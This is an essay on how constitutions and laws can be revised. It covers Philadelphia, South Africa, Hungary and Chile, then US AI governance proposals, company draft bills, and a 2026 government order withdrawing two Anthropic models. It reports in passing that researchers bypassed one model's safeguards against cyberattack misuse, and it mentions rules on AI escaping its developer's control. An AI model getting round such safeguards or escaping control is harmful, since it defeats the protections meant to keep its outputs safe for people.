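Ackerman and Elster can both be right. Few people see a reason to change the constitution until there is a crisis, when few are in a state to do it well. The practical problem is which decisions to take during the crisis and which to put off. Elster helps here by distinguishing upstream constraints, which bind drafters before they start, from downstream constraints, such as a referendum, which they face at the end.

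### Philadelphia: a new constitution in four months

The Articles of Confederation, the agreement that first joined the 13 American states, required every state legislature to consent to any amendment. Twice in the 1780s a single state blocked a tax that Congress badly needed. Congress then called a convention to revise the Articles. The delegates met behind closed doors in Philadelphia from May to September 1787, ignored their instructions and wrote a new constitution. They also changed the rule for adopting it, so that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only in the states that did.

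A little arithmetic shows how much the second change mattered. Suppose each state had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 13 would agree is

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25,

while the chance that at least nine would is over 99 per cent. Rhode Island, which had not even sent delegates, held out until 1790.

The delegates made amendment easier than under the Articles, but still hard. As Magliocca explains in *Article V Constitutional Conventions*, two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must ratify it. Critics had complained that the constitution lacked a list of rights, so Congress proposed one in 1789, and the states ratified the first ten amendments by the end of 1791.

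The same procedure failed with slavery. The delegates had barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress end the import of enslaved people, and after that the slave states had enough votes to block abolition. The country abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. An amendment procedure can correct an oversight within a few years and still fail to end a wrong that a large minority profits from.

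### South Africa: an interim constitution first

South Africa's negotiators split the writing of their constitution into two stages. The African National Congress (ANC) wanted an elected assembly to write it. The white minority government feared that an elected majority would write whatever it liked. In 1993 they agreed on an interim constitution, under which the country held its first election open to all races in April 1994. The new parliament would write the final constitution, but it would have to respect 34 principles that the negotiators had already settled, including fundamental rights, independent courts, the powers of the provinces and special majorities for amendments.

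The negotiators also planned for disagreement over the final text, which needed the votes of two thirds of the assembly within two years. A draft that won only a simple majority could go to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent. If it failed there, the country would elect a new assembly. The ANC won 63 per cent of the vote in the assembly election, so it could not reach two thirds alone.

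The assembly adopted its text in May 1996, just before the deadline. The Constitutional Court, which had to certify that the text met the 34 principles, refused in September. Among other faults, it found that the provinces would have too little power and that the bill of rights was too easy to amend. The assembly passed a corrected version in October, the Court approved it in December, and it took effect in February 1997.

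The correction took three months from refusal to approval, which is very fast for a constitution. The judges were already in place, they had a written standard to apply, and the drafters were still assembled. All three conditions would be worth copying. But most South Africans had no vote when the negotiators chose the principles that later limited their elected representatives. The ANC accepted this in exchange for a peaceful transfer of power. The arrangement also relied on each side believing that it could not defeat the other, and on both accepting the Court's ruling.

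### Hungary: the two-thirds rule

Hungary's communists and opposition agreed in 1989 to amend the constitution of 1949 instead of replacing it. The amendments changed almost all of its content and were generally regarded as temporary. But parliament still had a single chamber, and two thirds of its members could change anything in the constitution. This rule had mattered little when one party controlled parliament, but it became important once the electoral system favoured the largest party so strongly that about half the votes could win two thirds of the seats.

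In 1995 parliament added a safeguard, under which four fifths of its members had to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But two thirds could still repeal the safeguard, so the real threshold was

min(4/5, 2/3) = 2/3.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats. It repealed the four-fifths rule within months. Its members introduced a new constitution in parliament on 14 March 2011 and passed it on 18 April, without the support of any opposition party and without a referendum.

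Fidesz then passed several hundred "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change, as Molnár (2026) reports in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (roughly, "Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments"). An opposition that won an ordinary majority could have changed little.

In April 2026 Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, which won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, almost the same result that Fidesz had achieved in 2022, as Sadurski (2026) observes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*. In June the new government used its majority to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute. In July parliament voted by 139 to 6 to let itself remove a president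 who refuses to sign a constitutional amendment. Fidesz boycotted the vote, as New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports.

Sadurski calls this fighting fire with fire and is not sure that it will be good for Hungarian democracy. It is a correction because voters rejected what Fidesz had built, but it is also a second party rewriting the constitution by itself. The two-thirds rule has therefore failed in two ways: it let a party with little more than half the votes change everything, and it threatened to leave any party with less than two-thirds of the seats helpless.

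Hungary's next step looks more promising. On 4 December the government opened consultation on a bill that sets out how the country will write a new constitution, and citizens can comment until 15 January. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, reports that a body of 40 people would help prepare the text. The governing party would nominate ten of them, opposition parties in parliament six and parties without seats four. The other 20 would come from civil society groups, legal institutions and universities. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and to include a referendum.

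But the body would only assist the government, and Tisza keeps its two-thirds majority during the work. The referendum and a planned electoral reform are stronger checks. HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos* (2026) describes the reform, which would make elections more proportional so that no single party can easily win a constitutional majority. Under strict proportionality, Tisza's 54 per cent of the vote would have left it about 13 points short of two thirds, so it would have needed a partner.

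### Chile: two drafts, two rejections

After weeks of mass protest in 2019, Chile's parties agreed to ask voters whether they wanted to replace the 1980 constitution, which dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In October 2020, 78 per cent said yes. Voters then elected a convention of 155 members, where each article needed a two-thirds majority. The right won fewer than a third of the seats, so the other members could pass articles without its votes. The draft had 388 articles, and 62 per cent of voters rejected it in September 2022.

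Chile's parties tried again with tighter limits. They agreed on 12 principles, appointed 24 experts to write a first draft, and had voters elect a council of about 50 to revise it. This time the right controlled the council and moved the text towards its own views. In December 2023, 56 per cent of voters rejected the draft.

Each time, one side was strong enough to write the draft without the other. Many of the people who voted on the first draft had also played no part in electing the convention that wrote it. Turnout was only about 40 per cent in that election but 86 per cent in the referendum, where voting was compulsory.

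Chile's four years of work produced no new constitution, but the country also avoided adopting one that most people disliked. The old constitution stayed in force throughout, so voters could reject a draft without leaving the country with no constitution. In August 2022 Congress also lowered the majority needed for most constitutional amendments to four sevenths, so the old text is now easier to amend.

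| Case | Time spent drafting | Limits set beforehand | Who could reject the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | 4 months | An instruction to revise the Articles, which delegates ignored | Conventions in each state | In force since 1789, with 27 amendments |
| South Africa, 1994–96 | 2 years, under an interim constitution | 34 principles, a deadline and a two-thirds majority | Constitutional Court | In force since 1997 |
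| Hungary, 2011 | 5 weeks in parliament | A four-fifths rule, which the majority repealed | In effect, nobody outside the governing party | 17 amendments by July 2026, and a replacement planned |
| Chile, 2021–23 | 1 year, then 8 months | A few general limits, then 12 principles | Voters | Both drafts rejected |

### How long constitutions last

Four cases are too few to show which method usually works. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) provides the broadest evidence, using data on national constitutions since 1789 to examine why some last. Only half survive for more than 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had used mortality tables in 1789 to propose that every constitution expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next.

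If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a median life of 19 years would mean an annual risk of

1 − 2^(−1/19) ≈ 3.6 per cent,

or about 17 per cent over five years. But the risk is not constant. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions and that ambitious leaders are a principal threat to them. If AI packed a century of change into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and constitutions fell at the rate of events instead of the rate of years, only about 3 per cent would survive that decade. That is an extrapolation from a very simple model, but it suggests that governments should not assume their present constitutions will see them through.

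Flexible and inclusive constitutions tend to last longer. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, links endurance to fairly low thresholds for amendment and to judicial review, which lets courts adapt a text by reinterpreting it. When amendment is too hard, people who want change have to replace the whole document. A constitution is inclusive when an elected assembly or a referendum helps adopt it and people have a broad say in politics afterwards, which gives more of them a reason to defend it.

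The remaining feature is detail, which makes the parties settle more of their disputes at the start. Detail is a more surprising feature because a short constitution might seem easier to adapt. But a detailed constitution ages faster, so it has to be easy to amend. An assembly wrote Norway's constitution in about five weeks in 1814, and parliament has since amended it more than 300 times. It can adopt an amendment only after an election, so voters have a chance to change the parliament that decides.

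Massachusetts towns rejected a proposed constitution in 1778, mainly because the legislature had written it, as the historian Jill Lepore (2025) recounts in *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*. Many also objected that the people had no way to amend it, and the town of Lexington asked that "a door" be left open. A convention then wrote a new version that voters could amend. Massachusetts has used it since 1780 and amended it more than 100 times.

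The American constitution is the main exception. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton regard it as lacking all three features, because a small group wrote it, it has little detail, and it is very hard to change. The article adds that Norway's foreign ministry paid for the programme that published their paper.

How long a constitution lasts is also an imperfect measure of its success. Hungary's 1949 constitution formally lasted more than 60 years, but parliament rewrote nearly all of it in 1989. The American constitution permitted slavery for more than seven decades. Countries that can agree on an inclusive process may also have been more stable to begin with, so the process may explain only part of why their constitutions last.

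### Settling the procedure first

On the dispute between Ackerman and Elster, the cases suggest that reformers should use the short opening to settle the procedure for revision and leave most of the substance until they know more. People can often agree on a fair procedure while they are unsure who will win under it. The white minority in South Africa would hardly have obtained the 34 principles after the election, when the ANC would have had less reason to offer them. Procedure also matters more than substance for correcting mistakes, since a bad rule can be temporary if there is a good way to change it.

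Hungary shows that the procedure for writing a constitution must itself be hard to change. A four-fifths requirement offers little protection if a two-thirds majority can abolish it. The electoral system is part of the procedure too, because it determines how many voters a two-thirds majority represents. Chile shows that drafters need a reason to win over the other side while they write, and that voters may still reject the draft.

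Critics can object that procedure is never neutral. People who expect to lose under a procedural rule will fight it as hard as they would fight the substance, and South Africa's negotiators needed about two years, with several breakdowns and a great deal of political violence, to agree on their procedure. This difficulty is a good reason to begin before the crisis, though it doesn't make the substance any easier to settle. The finding about detail is harder to answer, because if detailed constitutions last longer, a text that says little except how to revise it may be fragile. An interim agreement with an expiry date avoids some of this problem because it doesn't need to last.

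### What a convention on AI could settle

A convention like MacAskill's would meet for one month when very rapid AI progress began, a quarter of the time the Philadelphia convention took. At the latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double almost seven times during a two-year assembly like South Africa's. Delegates could not write good permanent rules for AI, new weapons and space in a month, and because MacAskill would hold the meeting only when politicians were alarmed enough to attend, they would work in the haste and alarm that Elster warned about.

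Governments might be able to agree on an equivalent of South Africa's interim constitution. The agreement could run for a fixed period, such as 12 months, and list a few principles that any later treaty must respect. It could also name a body to check drafts against those principles and set the majority needed to revise the rules. Governments could negotiate nearly all of this before the threshold, when none of them knows who will be ahead.

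Such an agreement would still have to prohibit irreversible steps from the first day, even if it left everything else open. South Africa could wait two years for its final constitution because most of what happened in the meantime could be undone. During rapid AI progress, a developer could release a dangerous open-weight model or a government could automate its army while the delegates were still negotiating.

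The delegates would also have to decide what happens if they fail. In Chile, the old constitution stayed in force. If a failed convention meant the AI race resumed, the country in the lead could refuse every compromise and lose little. If failure meant the pause continued, countries that were behind could gain by stalling. A middle course would let development continue under fixed limits that loosen slowly, so that neither side would gain much if the talks failed.

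Philadelphia's nine-state rule would not transfer easily to the global assembly, modeled on the 1787 convention, that Guerreschi campaigns for in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*. Nine states could go ahead without the other four because they gained from union even if the rest stayed out. Limits on AI that left out either the United States or China would do little to slow the race, so each would have a veto whatever the rules were. The South African judges' authority also has no obvious equivalent, because no court exists whose ruling on AI both governments would accept.

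### Proposals to amend constitutions for AI

Lepore objects that technology executives are deciding matters of fundamental law that the people should decide, and wants Americans to use constitutional conventions and amendments to deal with AI. Lepore thinks the United States is a good place to start. The states have held nearly 250 conventions and ratified nearly 7,000 amendments, about two thirds of those put to voters, but no state has held a full convention since 1986. Lepore proposes a method but no draft amendment. This fits the advice to settle procedure first, but leaves unclear what an amendment on AI would contain.

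In BC Law Magazine's *A Tough History Lesson* (2026), Lepore argues that amending the US Constitution has proved much harder than the framers expected. Congress must also call a convention to propose amendments if two thirds of the state legislatures ask for one. *The Model Constitutional Convention* (2025), an article on a simulated convention, notes that this has never happened. One reason is the fear of a "runaway" convention that goes beyond its mandate, as the Philadelphia convention did. In *The Convention Method for Proposing Amendments*, Rappaport thinks reforms could remove this danger but expects considerable obstacles.

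Amendment can be quick when people already agree. The 26th Amendment, which lowered the US voting age to 18, was ratified by the states in 1971, 100 days after Congress proposed it. The length of tasks that AI can complete doubles in roughly the same time. No similar agreement about AI exists yet.

The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that private firms are already writing a constitution in effect, because their systems increasingly shape how people read, deliberate and decide. Stanger objects that citizens have no say in it and proposes a constitutional alternative. Companies can change a model's rules in a day, without the procedures that slow down a parliament. But users can't vote the companies out, so the people who live under these rules can't reverse them themselves.

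Other proposals are narrower. In March 2026 a bipartisan group in Minnesota introduced a bill to ask voters whether to amend the state constitution to deny free-speech rights to AI (Bomboy 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). Critics fear that the amendment could also restrict people who use AI to express themselves. Move to Amend, a campaign group, opposes any constitutional rights for AI in its *Statement on Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such amendments settle the question of AI rights early. If AI systems later turned out to be sentient, or the wording accidentally restricted human speech, a state would need another amendment to correct the mistake, though Minnesotans could amend their constitution far more easily than the country could amend the federal one.

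Albert and Frazier argue that constitution-making consists of many separate steps, which call for different degrees of popular participation, and that AI could prudently assist with some of them. A model could compare hundreds of existing constitutions or summarise a million public comments overnight, which would save time and leave the decisions to the delegates. A convention with one month to work would be tempted to use AI for most of the drafting as well. If it were writing rules for AI companies, it would then be relying on advice from those companies' own products. A writer in the Pennsylvania Journal argued on similar grounds in 1776 that legislators should not write the constitution that would bind them, because "Bodies of men have the same selfish attachments as individuals."

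## Who can block a later correction

The selfish attachments that worried the Pennsylvania writer matter again when a rule turns out to be wrong. A rule is reversible only if somebody has the power to reverse it and a reason to do so. After 2010 Hungary's opposition had good reason to repeal Fidesz's cardinal laws, but for 16 years it lacked the two thirds of seats it needed. The opposite case, in which the people who could change a rule benefit from it, is probably more common and harder to spot.

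### Voting against a reform that most would keep

The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that voters can turn down a reform that most of them would keep once they had it. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that will give 60 of them 10 each and cost the other 40 people 10 each. Forty people already know that they will gain. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each of them expects

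(20/60) × 10 − (40/60) × 10 = −3.3.

The reform fails by 60 votes to 40 because 20 of the people who would gain from it don't know this and vote no. If the government had made the reform anyway, those 20 would have found out that they gained, and a vote to repeal it would also have failed by 60 to 40.

Voters can also approve a reform that most of them later regret, but a majority then has a reason to repeal it. Majority voting is therefore better at removing bad reforms than at trying good ones. Fernandez and Rodrik noted that authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey had imposed trade reforms that businesses first opposed and later defended. Such governments can impose bad reforms just as easily, and voters cannot repeal them.

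A trial period would not win over the doubters in this example, since they can foresee that the 60 winners will vote to continue. Compensation might win them over. If each winner paid 6, each loser would receive 9. Winners would keep 4 and losers would lose only 1, so a doubter would expect to gain about 0.7 and vote yes. But once the reform was in place, the 60 winners could vote to stop paying. A promise to support people who lose their jobs to AI has the same weakness. Its value depends on those people's power to enforce it later, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that power to shrink as the economy stops depending on their work.

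### Companies that gain from the early rules

Step-by-step reform gives early winners time to organise, like the exporters and bankers Hellman studied. AI companies have begun organising. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that OpenAI asked for a "purely voluntary" national framework that would override state laws, and that Google, Meta and the investment firm a16z also wanted federal law to override them. The Senate rejected the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but Hung (2026) argues that pressure to move authority from the states to Washington has persisted.

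The companies do not always want the same thing. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the two companies backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for disasters caused by AI. Such disagreements give lawmakers a second opinion from within the industry, which they don't get when the companies agree.

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Under it, Congress would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and bar states from regulating the same risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. OpenAI argues that decisions about the pace of AI belong to democratic governments, not to any one company.

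*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what each provision would need in order to work. The override of state law could take effect at once, but the evaluations depend on methods that nobody has developed yet, including ways to measure recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed everything together, the state laws would disappear years before the federal system could replace them. Khan warns that the override and the design of the new institution are also the parts that Congress would find hardest to revisit.

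Khan also notes that the blueprint lets a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline for evaluating it. Suppose companies submit 20 models a year and CAISI has the staff to evaluate 12. The other eight are released without a finished evaluation, and the share of such models rises as the industry speeds up. OpenAI's design does keep a single official from deciding what the public may use, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. But CAISI would develop its measurements together with the companies it measures, so those companies could influence what counts as dangerous without any change to the statute.

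Overriding state laws also removes places where a correction could start. Suppose ten states each have a 10 per cent chance of fixing a gap in the rules in a given year, and Congress has a 5 per cent chance. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them fixes it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ × 0.95 ≈ 0.67.

With the states excluded, it is 0.05. States copy one another, so the true difference is smaller, and a fix in Illinois helps people in Ohio only if companies apply it everywhere. Companies also have a fair complaint about following many different rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks it would be reasonable to trade the state laws on catastrophic risk for strong federal versions of the same rules, but not to give up a much wider group of state laws.

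### Anthropic's leaked bill

The American Bazaar (2026) reports that on 10 June Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

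Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the main bill in Congress, such as its provisions on security and on AI that escapes its developer's control.

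The differences are clearest in who could act later.

| Proposal, 2026 | Who could stop a model | Who could tighten the rules later | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody before release | Congress, and CAISI for its test methods | Overridden |
| House discussion draft, June | Unclear | Congress, and the Commerce Department through regulations | Overridden for three years |
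| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Only Congress | Overridden |

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's published framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for. On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), and said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task.

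Amodei's account may well be accurate, but it implies that a bill nobody at the top had read could have shaped federal law for years. No company has yet blocked a correction to a federal AI law, because no such law exists. But the episode shows how early the drafting begins and how much of it the regulated companies do. Journalists and advocacy groups forced this revision within days, which they could not have done if the text had stayed confidential.

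The court requirement also has a more sympathetic explanation. Anthropic had recently lost two models to a sudden government order, and a company in that position would naturally want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. The clause protects companies from unfair orders, but it also makes it slower to stop a dangerous model.

### Enforcement powers with other uses

Comprehensive plans bring the opposite danger, because a government could use the powers needed to enforce them for other purposes. Krier raises this objection to Plan A, arguing that the worst horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce. Plan A would give governments network taps, which let inspectors monitor what a data centre is doing, and the ability to shut down most of the computing power used for training. The inspections would catch a country that broke the deal, but Krier sees little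 in them to stop a government from abusing its powers. For example, a government could, without breaking the treaty, refuse chip licences to companies that criticised it.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that governments already have this power. An American president can take control of a company's production under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, or use export controls to block a model. Officials can already see inside data centres if they want to. Network taps would let the public and foreign governments see inside too, so Plan A would spread power that is now concentrated.

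A commenter on the reply objects that a government that uses its existing powers loses a lot of political support and may be defeated in court. A president who wants to shut down a company's computers today has to improvise, and officials, judges and the company can all resist, whereas under Plan A trained inspectors would already have the equipment and a list of every chip. One of the plan's supporters concedes in the comments that it would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

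Publicity would help where people can act on what they learn. Soviet leaders in 1932 knew about the famine and faced nobody who could make them respond, and Krier doubts that the Chinese public could watch its regulators at all. The project's answer also depends on Plan A's transparency rules, which the plan describes as optional. A version that kept the chip controls but relaxed the publication rules would lose most of this defence.

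### Nineteen days in June

The United States tested both arguments in early June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing".

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards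 against misuse in cyberattacks. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method had uncovered a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It still thought governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law.

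On 26 June the department allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 returned to public sale on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mythos 5 remained available only to chosen partners. This feedback cycle took 19 days, and few laws have had one as short.

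The legal basis was much weaker. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department justified a ban on nearly all foreigners by citing a rule on military intelligence in a few countries. It calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) considers the authority plausible but the facts unclear. A legal technology firm sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later, so the courts had little time to decide whether it was lawful.

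Before the June ban, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop any permit system without a plausible statutory basis. But the government withdrew two leading models for weeks, which supports the AI Futures Project's claim that it already has the power to do this. The episode also supports Krier, because outsiders could not tell whether the withdrawal was a security measure or a punishment. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, and it disclosed no specific threat.

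The department that issued the order could easily reverse it, but everyone else could only complain. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, allied governments that wanted its models and, according to the Atlantic Council, the support of more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders. A small company without that support might have waited much longer for a reversal.

The wider practice outlasted the order. In August the administration finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. Secrecy lets officials revise the framework quickly and prevents the people it affects from campaigning to amend it, since they have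 never read it.

### Expiry dates and reviews

A law with an expiry date lapses unless politicians agree to renew it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until they agree to change it. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 60 per cent chance of supporting a given bill. All three agree 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, of the time. That is the chance of correcting a permanent law that needs it, and also the chance of renewing a law that is due to expire.

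After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two allowed investigators to demand business records, and the government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress kept renewing the power until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the collection in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the programme. The expiry date forced a vote each time, but the votes did little to check the programme until members and the public knew about it.

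Useful laws can also lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that warn one another about attacks, expired during a government shutdown in October 2025 despite support from both parties, and Congress had to revive it the following month. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency powers and bans on state lawmaking, where ending the rule does limited harm. They are a poor fit for a ban on irreversible steps, which would end by default if Congress deadlocked.

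Under the House draft, later introduced as the FRONTIER Act, the audits and the freeze on state powers would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The shared deadline gives companies that want to keep the freeze a reason to support the audits too. But at the latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years. Bullock fears that the country could be stuck with a framework designed for 2026 while states could not pass the stronger laws that would otherwise have followed.

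Compulsory reviews are gentler but often achieve little. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) that reviews required by law most often led to no change, while agencies more often acted on reviews they had chosen to do. A review works better if its recommendations take effect unless somebody stops them. For about a decade before 1988, Congress closed no major military base, because members fought for the bases in their own districts. It then set up independent commissions to list bases for closure, and each list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. Five rounds of these closures shut more than 350 sites. A similar commission could update the thresholds in an AI law, though companies would then lobby the commission.

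### Evaluators and courts

The independence of evaluators depends a great deal on who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

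Under the Illinois law, AI companies pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. The House draft would partly address this by letting the government license auditors and withdraw their licences, but a company might be able to ignore a good auditor's findings. Khan suggests that government staff could do the testing themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers. Companies would then no longer pay their own auditors, but whichever department employed the staff, which in June was Commerce, would gain power.

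Courts are the usual protection against such a department, but they are slow. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have had to win its case before it could stop a model. In June it stopped two models without going to court. A law could let an order take effect at once but end after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the same limit federal judges normally face when they issue an emergency order without hearing the other side. Under that rule, the June order would have expired on 26 June, the day the department began to relax it. To extend it, officials would have had to show a judge the evidence they had given Anthropic only verbally. A mistaken block would cost two weeks of sales, while a mistaken release of an open-weight model could not be undone.

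The judge would still need technical advice. If the only people able to give it worked for the company or the department, the judge would have to choose between two interested parties.
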